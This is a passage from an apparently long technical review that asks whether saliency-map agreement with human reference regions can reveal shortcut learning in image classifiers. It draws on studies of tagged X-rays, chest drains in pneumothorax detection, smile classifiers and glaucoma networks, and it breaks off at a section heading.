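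They verified reliance directly. Let $c$ be the cue and $j$ the class that it marks. The *spurious score* is the probability that adding the cue moves an image into class $j$ when the model had put it elsewhere:

$$P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \ne j\big).$$

They counted a model as a shortcut model if this score was above 0.85, and as a normal model if it was below 0.1 for every class and every cue. This separates the two groups clearly but leaves out models that rely only partly on a cue, as Bang and colleagues' digit network seems to have done.

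The researchers computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. They then measured how similar certain pairs of maps looked:

- The *known-signal* measure compares the shortcut model's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value means that the map reveals the shortcut to someone who looks at the right image.
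- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the two models' maps of the same clean image. A high value means that someone who sees only clean images gets no hint that anything is wrong.
- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two models' maps of the same marked image. A high value means that the normal model looks as suspicious as the shortcut model.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays, with the value for the tag first and the value for the blur second.

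| Map method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm reliance on a visible cue if the user already suspects it, but cannot reveal an unknown one, and that maps fail for the blur even when the user knows about it. They also found that the maps of normal models tended to highlight the tag. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient map had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag-only map, while the shortcut model's map, which should have been closer, had 0.71. If this finding is right, a sound model would score badly against any reference that marks the dog,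 because the picture contains a tag.

### The missing baseline

The figures support this conclusion less firmly than they seem to. Adebayo and colleagues treat similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. By that rule, three of the four methods produced clearly different maps for the shortcut model and the normal model on clean X-rays, which is the kind of hint the cause-for-concern measure was meant to detect. Only guided backpropagation, with a similarity of 0.75, fits the claim that the two models produce similar maps for clean images.

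Whether 0.37 is low depends on how similar the maps of two normal models are. Networks that start from different random weights can produce different maps even if they learn the same rule. If two normal models also have a similarity of 0.37, the shortcut had no effect on the maps for clean images, whereas a similarity of 0.80 would mean it had a large effect. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but the baselines they report are for pairs of random-noise images (below 0.00023) and pairs of natural images (below 0.005).

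Those baselines don't carry over to model maps, because of the way the measure works. It is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. For windows $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)},$$

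where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. If both windows are blank, everything except the constants disappears and the result is 1. Two maps that are mostly empty can therefore look similar even if they highlight different things. The ideal tag-only map is almost entirely empty, so a normal model's map may match it well just by being sparse.

The brightness of the maps also affects the index. For two windows of unrelated noise with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, the index is $c_2/(2\sigma^2 + c_2)$. With the usual $c_2 = 0.0009$ for images scaled from 0 to 1, that is 0.04 when $\sigma = 0.1$ but 0.998 when $\sigma = 0.001$, so two windows of faint, unrelated noise score as almost identical.

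Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found this problem when they applied the same three measures to artificial heatmaps. Heatmaps of noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure and 0.996 on the other two. Ideal heatmaps, designed to show exactly what each model used, scored 1.000, 0.991 and 0.990. The scores barely differed between ideal heatmaps and noise. Differences in scaling could explain why noise scored close to 1 here and close to 0 in the other study.

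An appendix table in Adebayo and colleagues' paper appears to report the same known-signal comparison for hand X-rays under a different name, but its values for the blur are 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 instead of 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.13. Its values for the tag are close to those above. Unless the two tables measure different things, the paper gives contradictory evidence on whether maps can reveal a blur.

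The condition for an unknown cue is also stricter than most developers would face, because it assumes that they look only at clean images. A tag that marks one class in the training data will usually mark that class in test data from the same source. A developer who scores every test image will therefore include the tagged ones without knowing it, while someone who inspects a handful of maps may miss them. The known-signal results for the tag are then relevant, because a map that falls on the tag lowers agreement with a reference that marks the bones, even if nobody has noticed the tag.

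### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV results, influence-function results, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

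| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who saw TCAV scores and had been warned rejected the shortcut model. On this basis, Adebayo and colleagues judge the maps ineffective. But people who saw maps gave the shortcut model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, even without a warning. People who saw only predictions and had no warning rated both models the same. The maps seem to have created some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the model. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than this. For example, people who had been warned and saw only predictions rated the shortcut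 model higher than the normal one.

The participants judged the maps by eye, without a reference map or agreement score. The study is therefore evidence about how well people notice a strange map, but it did not test whether a score would have flagged the same model.

### Telling the models apart by machine

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity measure with a test that has a natural baseline. They trained a classifier to look at one heatmap and decide whether it came from a shortcut model or a sound one. An accuracy of 50% means that the heatmap contains nothing the classifier can use. In theory, the best possible classifier has an average loss of

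$$1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

bits, where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same heatmaps and 1 if their heatmaps never coincide. The classifiers fell too far short of this ideal for the loss to be a good estimate, so the researchers report accuracy.

For each cue they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 models of each kind, and the researchers tested it on the remaining 30, so it could not succeed by memorising individual models. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the classifier reached these accuracies:

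| Images | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Shortcut class, marked | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Shortcut class, clean | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Other classes, marked | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Other classes, clean | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On 3dshapes, which has computer-generated scenes with solid objects, overall accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three cues.

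The row for clean images of the shortcut class is the strongest response to Adebayo and colleagues, because it shows that a shortcut can be detected from heatmaps even when the cue is absent. But the classifier was trained on 140 labelled models, half of which used the cue it had to detect. A developer usually has one model and no labelled examples of how a shortcut changes its heatmaps.

A classifier with an accuracy of 0.80 can also give more false warnings than correct ones when few models rely on the square. If one model in ten relies on it, and the classifier is right 80% of the time for both kinds of model, it will flag 8 of every 100 models correctly and 18 wrongly, so only 31% of its warnings will be correct. Combining results from many images for the same model would help, but less so if the classifier makes the same mistake on all of them.

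An agreement score would not necessarily pick up the same information. Cardozo and colleagues also tried ideal heatmaps that showed only the location of the feature in use. On clean images of other classes, the classifier did no better than chance with these (0.49), because an ideal map looks the same for both models there. With real heatmaps it reached 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites and at least 0.98 on 3dshapes, so it must have used something other than the shortcut's location, such as fine patterns in the heatmap that differ between the two ways of training. The researchers note that people often cannot see these differences. Agreement with a reference region would miss most of them too, since it measures only how much of the map falls in one place.

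### Rules that involve several regions

Each shortcut described so far has been a single cue. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) tested saliency maps on networks that combine several parts of an image. Each image was 64×64 pixels and black, with up to three white objects in random positions: the letter A or B, a large box (10×10) and a small box (4×4). In two tasks, the rule for labelling an image depended on one object, either the large box or the letter. In another, it depended on both boxes. Four tasks used conditional rules. In one of these, the label depended on the small box if the large box was present, and on the letter otherwise.

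The researchers trained a convolutional network on each task and tested it separately on every combination of objects. Accuracy was at least 90% on each combination. Since many combinations differ by just one object, this is good evidence that the network had learned the intended rule rather than a substitute. They then measured the share of each map's total that fell on the relevant objects, which is the same measure as relevance mass. They called a map successful if this share was above 0.5, and a failure if irrelevant objects received more than relevant ones.

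When the answer depended on one object, most of the 15 methods and variants averaged above 0.5. The exceptions were the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related DeconvNet. Adebayo and colleagues used four methods, including three of these, so some of their negative findings may reflect the choice of method. Even the better methods gave less weight to the relevant object when irrelevant ones were also in the picture.

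When several objects were relevant, average scores were mostly below 0.5. Only one method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded on every combination in any of these five tasks, and only in the task that required both boxes. In the conditional example above, the map for an image with the large box, no small box and the letter B should highlight the large box, because changing the letter would not change the answer. Most methods gave the letter more weight than the box. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so its maps for a network that used the large box looked much like those for a network that ignored it.

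The threshold of 0.5 is hard to reach for such small objects. The 4×4 box covers 0.4% of the image, so a map with 40% of its total there would fail, even though that is about 100 times what an evenly spread map would have there. Object size also affects the comparison between relevant and irrelevant objects. If a map highlights both boxes equally strongly, the large one gets 86% of their combined total. Some of the failures may therefore be milder than the scores indicate, but that does not make it easier to use the maps to tell the rules apart.

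This is a problem for detecting real shortcuts, since a model can easily learn to use a tag when an image has one and the object when it doesn't. Its map of a tagged image may also highlight the object, which raises its agreement score, while a sound model's map may highlight the tag, which lowers its score. Both errors bring the two models' scores closer together. Kim and colleagues found the same decline from simple to complex rules with the larger networks AlexNet and VGG-16 and networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, each method's worst results were well below 0.5 even for rules with one object.

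### A corner marker that is no longer there

A demonstration in the 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a more hopeful result for clean images, using a method that Adebayo and colleagues did not test. It compares two small convolutional networks that distinguish cats from cars. One had learned to rely on a white 5×5 marker in the corner of the photograph, and the other had never seen the marker in training. On marked photographs, the peak of the shortcut network's attention map fell on the corner 96% of the time with the gradient and 100% with Grad-CAM, while the other network's peak rarely fell there. On clean photographs, the shortcut network's peak still fell on the empty corner 56% of the time with the gradient and 92% with Grad-CAM.

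The gradient in the corner can be just as large without the marker because it measures how the model's output would change if the corner became brighter. Integrated gradients from a black baseline, however, are always zero in a black corner. A map of sensitivity can therefore reveal a cue that is missing from the image, while a map of contributions may not. This only helps if the cue always appears in the same place, because otherwise no particular part of a clean image is suspicious.

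The book attributes Grad-CAM's higher figure to its averaging of gradients, which smooths out noise in individual pixels. That explains why the map is steadier, but not why the peak lands on an empty corner, since Grad-CAM can highlight only cells in which some feature map is active. The way the network treats the image border might contribute, although the sound network's results on marked photographs make a general preference for corners unlikely. A figure for the sound network on clean photographs would help settle this, but the table does not include one.

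This is an illustration more than a measurement. According to the preface, an AI model wrote the book. The percentages are also all multiples of 4, which suggests they come from only a few dozen photographs.

The recent demonstration used a small convolutional network, an established kind of model. Bang, Adebayo, Kim and their colleagues also used convolutional networks, in work published between 2022 and 2024. Their error rates may not hold for vision transformers, since Nishankar and colleagues found that the same map method can behave very differently from one transformer to another. Anyone interpreting an agreement score for a transformer would do best to plant a shortcut in the same architecture and measure the error rates again.

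## High agreement in models that rely on a shortcut

The coloured square in Bang and colleagues' experiment was away from the digit, but shortcuts in real data can lie anywhere in an image. If a cue lies on the object or covers the whole image, a model that relies on it can still agree well with a human reference. This can also happen if the cue is missing from the images that researchers score, or if the model uses it alongside valid evidence.

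### Colour, texture and shape

Suppose every apple in a collection is red, and one model recognises apples by shape and another by colour. Hiding the apple removes the evidence both models use, and on a 7×7 Grad-CAM grid both maps cover the apple. A score that compares only locations can't distinguish the models, but testing them on a photograph of a green apple would.

With a finer map, the model that relies on the shortcut may even score higher. Suppose an object is a square of 10×10 pixels and the reference region covers all of it. The shape model's map highlights only the object's outline, which is one pixel wide and has 36 pixels, while the colour model's map highlights the whole surface. Both maps lie entirely inside the reference region, so relevance mass is 1 for both, but IoU is 0.36 for the shape model and 1.00 for the colour model.

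Bang and colleagues surveyed 195 ImageNet classifiers and found that some had high agreement but low accuracy. They suggest that such a model might look at an apple but use only its colour. They did not test this, and a simpler explanation is that a weak classifier can look at a dog and still get the breed wrong.

Texture raises the same problem. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, mention earlier work in which classifiers counted patches of texture instead of learning the intended features. An object's surface texture lies inside any outline of it. Texture isn't always a shortcut, since stripes are good evidence for a zebra when the alternatives are other animals. But a model that needs only stripes might also label a striped sofa a zebra, and comparing its attention with an outline of the zebra cannot show whether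 it needs the animal's shape as well.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give an example with real photographs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained classifiers for English springer spaniels on top of the same frozen network. They let one classifier use any evidence and pushed another to rely on the dog's nose. In their example pictures, the Grad-CAM maps of both spread over the head. Neither classifier was using a shortcut, because a nose is valid evidence. But the maps did not reveal the difference in what the two had learned to use, and they might equally have failed to reveal reliance on an invalid feature of the head.

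Widening a reference region to avoid false alarms can bring a shortcut inside it. The smile classifier that had learned to use hair colour scored badly when the reference was the mouth. In Bang and colleagues' examples, its maps often highlighted the hair or an eyebrow. They suggest that the reference could include the whole face. This would cause fewer false alarms for sound models, but it would also count the eyebrow as valid evidence, even though it often reveals the person's hair colour.

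### Chest drains beside a collapsed lung

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on the drain is detecting the treatment, so it will do worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this in a network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were on images without a drain. He then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80%. The network's AUC, the probability that an image with the disease scores higher than one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with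 a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

These figures do not quite fit together. If the researchers compared both groups with the same disease-free images, the overall AUC must be the weighted average of the two:

$$0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 = 0.91.$$

The paper does not explain the difference from 0.87. But the gap between the groups is large, and a second study confirms that drains have this effect.

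Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. For pneumothorax on one side, an algorithm trained on public data had an AUC of 0.601 when the patient had no chest drain and 0.767 when the patient had one. The weighted average of these matches the overall AUC of 0.726. A later algorithm, trained on images with every pneumothorax outlined, had a smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.831 without a drain and 0.892 with one.

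Rueckel and colleagues' data do not support the alternative explanation for this gap, that doctors mainly drained large pneumothoraces, which are easier to see. The space between lung and chest wall was more than 2 cm wide in 28% of the cases with a drain and 32% of those without. Both algorithms also did worse when more of the disease-free images showed drains, as we would expect if a drain raised the score by itself.

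Other studies also suggest that models use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, did poorly on pneumothorax cases without drains and improved as the share of cases with drains rose. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) attached small classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP, a model for medical images and text. In the later layers, these classifiers predicted pneumothorax with more confidence on disease-free images with a drain than on those without. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference between men and women in how well a classifier detected pneumothorax, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the test data for drains.

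When a model's map highlights a drain, its agreement score depends on the reference. A drain often crosses the lung, so the map will agree with a mask of the lungs. An outline of the trapped air is a stricter reference, but the drain may pass through that area too, and one cell of a coarse map can contain both. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not compute model maps, so we don't know how their classifier would have scored.

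Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) found that a saliency map can fall on the chest whether or not the diagnosis is right. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, they trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on ChestX-ray14. They divided each Grad-CAM map's relevance mass inside the thorax by the level expected by chance, so a uniform map would score 1. At the training hospital and two external sites, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect positive findings.

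At the training hospital, 63.6% of the network's positive findings were wrong. When Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half with the highest scores, 64.8% were wrong. In X-rays from Hanoi, the same selection lowered the error rate from 56.6% to 50.3%, but selecting the findings furthest above the decision threshold lowered it to 42.1%. The study tested whether maps reveal errors, which can have causes other than shortcuts. It still shows that a map on the right part of the body is weak evidence that the model has interpreted that part correctly.

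The map method can also create agreement that does not come from the classifier. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) introduces PACE, which multiplies the classifier's map by a second signal that the classifier never receives. With a lenient overlap threshold, PACE agreed better with radiologists' boxes than the ordinary class activation map. But for all three architectures, it agreed less well with an occlusion test of what changed the classifier's output. PACE could therefore raise the agreement score of a classifier that relies on drains without changing what the classifier uses.

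A person who looks at the maps may notice a shortcut that a score misses. *MedicalPatchNet* shows an X-ray on which a classifier wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax, and maps from all four methods highlighted the chest tube. A reader who knows what a chest tube is can recognise the shortcut at once. If the same maps were reduced to a single score for overlap with the lungs, highlighting the tube could raise that score.

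### Signals spread over the whole image

Scanners differ in noise, sharpness and contrast, and these differences can affect every pixel. If one hospital treats sicker patients, a model can predict disease from the texture of that hospital's images. Achara and colleagues cite studies in which medical classifiers relied on features related to scanner type. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clinical records often omit such properties of the image signal, so researchers can't find the affected images by sorting on recorded attributes.

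Small contributions from across an image can add up to most of a model's output without showing clearly on a map. Suppose an image has 100 cells and a lesion fills five of them. The lesion contributes 0.30 to the model's score, or 0.06 per cell. The scanner's texture contributes 0.70, spread evenly over all 100 cells at 0.007 each. The map then has a value of 0.067 in each lesion cell and 0.007 everywhere else.

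The strongest cell is on the lesion, so the map counts as a hit in the pointing game. A threshold of one standard deviation above the mean selects exactly the five lesion cells, so the IoU is 1. Relevance mass is 0.335, which is low in absolute terms but nearly seven times the chance level of 0.05. If the researcher rescales the map to a range of 0 to 1, as Nishankar and colleagues did, every cell outside the lesion becomes 0 and relevance mass rises to 1. The rescaled map shows no trace of the texture, which supplied 70% of the score.

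Achara and colleagues studied a cue that may be this diffuse. They trained a network to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, on X-rays in which nearly all the patients with effusion were women and nearly all the others were men. On balanced test data, a ResNet-50 trained this way was right only 26% of the time for the combination of sex and diagnosis on which it did worst. The researchers compared its maps with those of a network that predicted sex and a network trained on balanced data. The regions that seemed to account for the shortcut were scattered over the image.

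They suggest that shadows from breast tissue may explain part of this, but they are not certain that the cue is diffuse. A different architecture, InceptionV3, showed some signs of more localised cues. They compared maps only between models, so their experiment does not show how the biased network would have scored against a radiologist's outline.

Achara and colleagues used their maps to reduce the influence of suspicious regions on the network's predictions, but this helped little on the X-rays, where accuracy in the worst group rose only from 26% to 30%. On celebrity portraits, where a similar network had learned to link hair colour with gender, the same method raised it from 21% to 75%. A diffuse cue would explain the difference, since no small set of regions would contain it. Achara and colleagues also suggest that the method could not easily strengthen the valid evidence because effusions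 appear in different places.

### Missing cues and redundant evidence

A map of contributions may not show a cue that is missing from the image. If a researcher tests a pneumothorax classifier only on untreated patients, who have no chest drain, the maps will show whatever else the classifier uses. They may highlight the edge of the collapsed lung and agree well with an expert's map, even if the classifier relies on the drain in most other images. Reference maps usually cover only a small part of a dataset, so the result depends on whether that part includes images with the cue.

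A model can rely on the absence of a cue. Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and added a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. When they marked the largest share of the zebras, the network labelled every unmarked picture a horse. It mislabelled the unmarked zebras because the watermark was missing, and a missing watermark has no particular location. Any region highlighted on the map might therefore look like evidence from the animal.

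When the researchers marked fewer zebras, the networks learned both the animals and the watermark. Even with half the zebras marked, 75% of all training pictures had no watermark, so the networks still needed to recognise the animals. Hinns and Martens divided each picture into named parts, such as eyes, mane and hooves, and ranked them by their average value on the map. With 25% of the zebras marked, the watermark had an average rank of about 2.3 on pictures that all contained it. More than one other part ranked above it on average, so a score based only on the strongest part would often have missed the watermark.

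Occlusion and gradient maps can both miss a tag when a network outputs $\max(\text{horse}, \text{tag})$. If the horse has the value 0.9 and the tag 0.8, a small change to the tag has no effect, so the gradient map falls entirely on the horse and agreement with the human reference is perfect. If something hides most of the horse and its value drops to 0.3, the output is still 0.8 because of the tag. The network relies on the tag whenever the horse is hard to see, but maps of clear pictures do not show this reliance.

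Hinns and Martens' results also support using maps. The watermark stood out in their rankings once they had watermarked about 15% of the zebra pictures. Even at 25%, accuracy on pictures with and without the watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so the maps showed the problem earlier. But the researchers already knew to look for the watermark and had included it in their list of parts. A developer with only an outline of the zebra would have had to notice a somewhat lower score and work out the reason.

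### How much a good score lowers the risk

The value of a good score depends on how many shortcuts lie inside the reference region. The following numbers are assumptions chosen to show the effect. Suppose that 30% of models use a shortcut, and that the test flags 90% of the models whose shortcut lies outside the region. Suppose it also flags 10% of the models with an in-region shortcut and 10% of sound models, because it can't tell these two groups apart. If a fraction $q$ of shortcut models use an in-region shortcut, the probability that a model which passes still uses a shortcut is

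$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3\,(0.1 + 0.8q)}{0.3\,(0.1 + 0.8q) + 0.7 \times 0.9}.$$

For 1,000 models, 300 of which use a shortcut, this gives:

| Shortcuts inside the region | Shortcut models that pass | Sound models that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |
| Half | 150 | 630 | 19.2% |
| All | 270 | 630 | 30.0% |

A pass lowers the risk from 30% to 4.5% if all the shortcuts lie outside the region, but doesn't lower it at all if they all lie inside. In the middle row, 135 of the 150 shortcut models that pass use an in-region shortcut, so most of the shortcuts that remain after a developer selects models by agreement score are ones the score can't detect.

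Repeating the test with other map methods is of limited help because, even if each repetition gave independent results, it would remove models whose shortcut lies inside the region at the same rate as sound models. In the middle row, the risk would never fall below 150/850, or about 18%. It could rise above 30% if all the shortcuts lay inside the region and the shortcut models scored better than sound ones, as the colour model did in the 10×10 example.

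The assumptions idealize the test. Real tests may flag far more than 10% of sound models, and a model can rely on a shortcut only partly. The most important unknown is $q$, which experiments with planted shortcuts can't estimate because the researchers choose where to put the cue.

### Maps of concepts

One reply to these objections is to map what the model uses as well as where. Concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, traces the output back through one channel, or feature map, at a time. It produces a separate map $R_{i,k}$ for each channel $k$, and these maps add up, at least approximately, to the ordinary one:

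$$M_i = \sum_k R_{i,k}.$$

Researchers then look at the images that activate a channel most strongly to work out what it responds to. In the apple example, suppose one channel responds to red surfaces and another to round outlines. The colour model might get 90% of its score through the first channel and 10% through the second, and the shape model the reverse. Their total maps could still be identical, but their maps for each channel would differ.

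Fel and colleagues tested a related approach using X-rays with chest drains. They trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, represented the image model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of 12,288. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without pneumothorax, then used a language model to describe each one and classify it as a spurious cue or evidence of the disease.

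The language model had no drain labels, but it identified features for drains crossing the chest. When its instructions did not mention tubes, it also picked out electrode leads, text printed on the image and image borders. An outline of the lungs would not have separated the drains from the disease, so this answers the objection for objects that are visible and can be named.

Fel and colleagues then penalised the classifier for relying on these features. Without the penalty, its accuracy was 33.3% on the combination of disease and drain status where it did worst, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Some penalised versions matched or exceeded the balanced classifier, which suggests that the features captured the shortcut. But the test set had only 25 patients per combination, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers also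 used drain labels in the validation data to choose their settings, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do.

Finding a concept inside a network does not show that the network relies on it. The sparse autoencoder features were candidates because they separated the two classes in the training data. In Achara and colleagues' X-ray experiment, a simple classifier predicted a patient's sex from the internal features of the biased ResNet-50 with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was almost as high (0.909) for the network trained on balanced data, although that network did much better on the worst group. Concept relevance propagation partly avoids this problem by tracing contributions to the output, but those contributions still have to be faithful.

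A shortcut may also involve more than one feature. Fel and colleagues got better results when they penalised eight directions in the network's internal space instead of one. They suggest this could be because drains vary in position and course, or because the method found several different cues. Someone who inspected only the strongest concept might therefore see only part of the shortcut.

The hardest cases are still those in which nobody can name the feature. If scanner texture activates a channel, the example images may look like ordinary X-rays to both a radiologist and a language model. If every apple in the collection is red, the same kind of picture will most activate both the "red" channel and the "round" channel. Someone who looks at the examples may call both channels "apple" and conclude that the model uses valid evidence. Showing what each channel responds to would require red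 objects that aren't round, or apples that aren't red.

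## Low agreement in models that rely on valid evidence

A model can rely on valid evidence and still agree poorly with a human reference. The reference may leave out some of that evidence, the model map may show it in the wrong place, or the agreement score may be low because the model uses only part of the reference region. A follow-up test can correct the false alarm, but a developer who skips it may reject a model that works.

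### Three smile classifiers

Bang and colleagues trained a smile classifier three times on photographs in which hair colour was unrelated to smiling. The three networks were almost equally accurate. The researchers compared each network's Grad-CAM maps with outlines of separate parts of the face. The table shows how often the map's peak fell on each part, and the last column adds the figures for mouth and nose.

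| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Mouth or nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 54.5% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 68.7% |

Network B resembles the earlier classifier that had learned to use hair colour if we measure only how often the attention peak falls on the mouth. That classifier's peak never did, and any practical threshold that flagged it would also flag B. But B's peak fell on the hair in only 0.2% of photographs, and a network trained in the same way had done well when hair colour did not predict smiling.

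A smile lifts the cheeks and widens the nose as well as changing the mouth, so B's evidence is probably valid. If the reference includes both the mouth and the nose, the gap between A and B shrinks from 84 percentage points to 31. Most of the original gap therefore came from an incomplete reference.

The experiment does not rule out every shortcut, because Bang and colleagues balanced only hair colour. If people wearing lipstick smiled more often in these photographs, a network could have learned to rely on lipstick, and its peak would fall on the mouth. In that case, network A, which has the best score, would be the most suspect of the three. B is also somewhat uncertain because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so a peak on the nose may come partly from the cheeks beside it.

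### Legitimate context

Evidence outside the object can be valid too, like the tracks under a streetcar. Whether such evidence is valid depends on where people will use the model. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* that a portable X-ray machine suggests that the patient is hospitalised and so may be more likely to have pneumonia. A classifier that uses signs of a portable machine may do well in the hospital that supplied its training images, but it would do worse in one that uses portable machines for everyone.

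A box around the pneumonia excludes these signs, so the classifier gets the same low score in both hospitals. The score shows that the model used something outside the box. Someone still has to decide whether that evidence will still be linked to the disease in the new setting.

### Signs of glaucoma that doctors may not use

There may be valid evidence of glaucoma that experts don't know about. The disease damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in photographs of the retina by examining the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A hollow in the middle of the disc grows and the rim around it thins, usually first in the lower and upper parts of the side nearer the temple (the temporal inferior and temporal superior sectors).

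In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks on photographs of the optic disc and tested which sectors of the disc the networks' saliency maps highlighted. They used nine methods to make the maps but dropped two because their maps changed too little after they retrained the networks with wrong labels on half the images. They divided each photograph into seven regions, six sectors of the disc and everything outside it, and found which region contained most of the map's strongest pixels.

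The table shows how often each of the main regions ranked first when the networks predicted glaucoma. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on diseased eyes and the accuracy on healthy eyes, so chance is 0.5. The figures are for the best network on each collection.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | Temporal | Temporal inferior | Temporal superior | Nasal | Outside disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
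| Same sources as training | 0.97 | 23.1% | 17.2% | 10.3% | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| REFUGE | 0.89 | 21.9% | 14.4% | 7.1% | 17.8% | 23.9% |
| DRISHTI-GS1 | 0.85 | 26.4% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| G1020 | 0.53 | 25.1% | 10.9% | 7.3% | 16.9% | 28.2% |

On images from the same sources as the training data, the temporal and temporal inferior sectors ranked first most often, which roughly matches what doctors look for. Even there, the temporal superior sector did not stand out. On the other three collections, the temporal inferior sector ranked below both the nasal sector and the area outside the disc. Sigut and colleagues suggest that agreement with medical criteria depends on how well a network generalizes to new data. The figures for the temporal inferior sector follow the same order as accuracy, but four collections are too few to establish a connection.

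The networks still worked fairly well on REFUGE and DRISHTI-GS1, so low agreement there may be partly a false alarm. Sigut and colleagues cite an experiment that hid larger and larger parts of the retina around the disc. Its results suggested that the area outside the disc contains useful information, for instance in the layers of nerve fibres. Doctors had also diagnosed some patients in the training data from visual field tests or scans of the optic nerve. A network trained on those diagnoses could learn signs that doctors do not look for in a photograph.

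Part of the disagreement may also come from the size of the regions. In the usual division of the disc, the nasal and temporal sectors are much wider than the other four, and a larger region will contain more of a map's strongest pixels by chance. Sigut and colleagues don't report the level expected by chance for each region. If they did, the narrow temporal inferior sector would probably look more important than it does in the table.

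But the study can't rule out a real shortcut. The training and test images came from two sources: the researchers' own hospital collection, where 191 of 254 photographs showed glaucoma, and a public one, where 172 of 485 did. A network that recognised only the source could label every hospital image as glaucoma and every public image as not glaucoma, and be right on (191 + 313)/739, or 68%, of them. The results on REFUGE and DRISHTI-GS1 show that the networks had learned more than this, though they may still have relied partly on the source. Their failure on G1020 is weak evidence either way, because the people who compiled that collection consider it very hard to classify automatically.

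### Chest X-ray maps against radiologists

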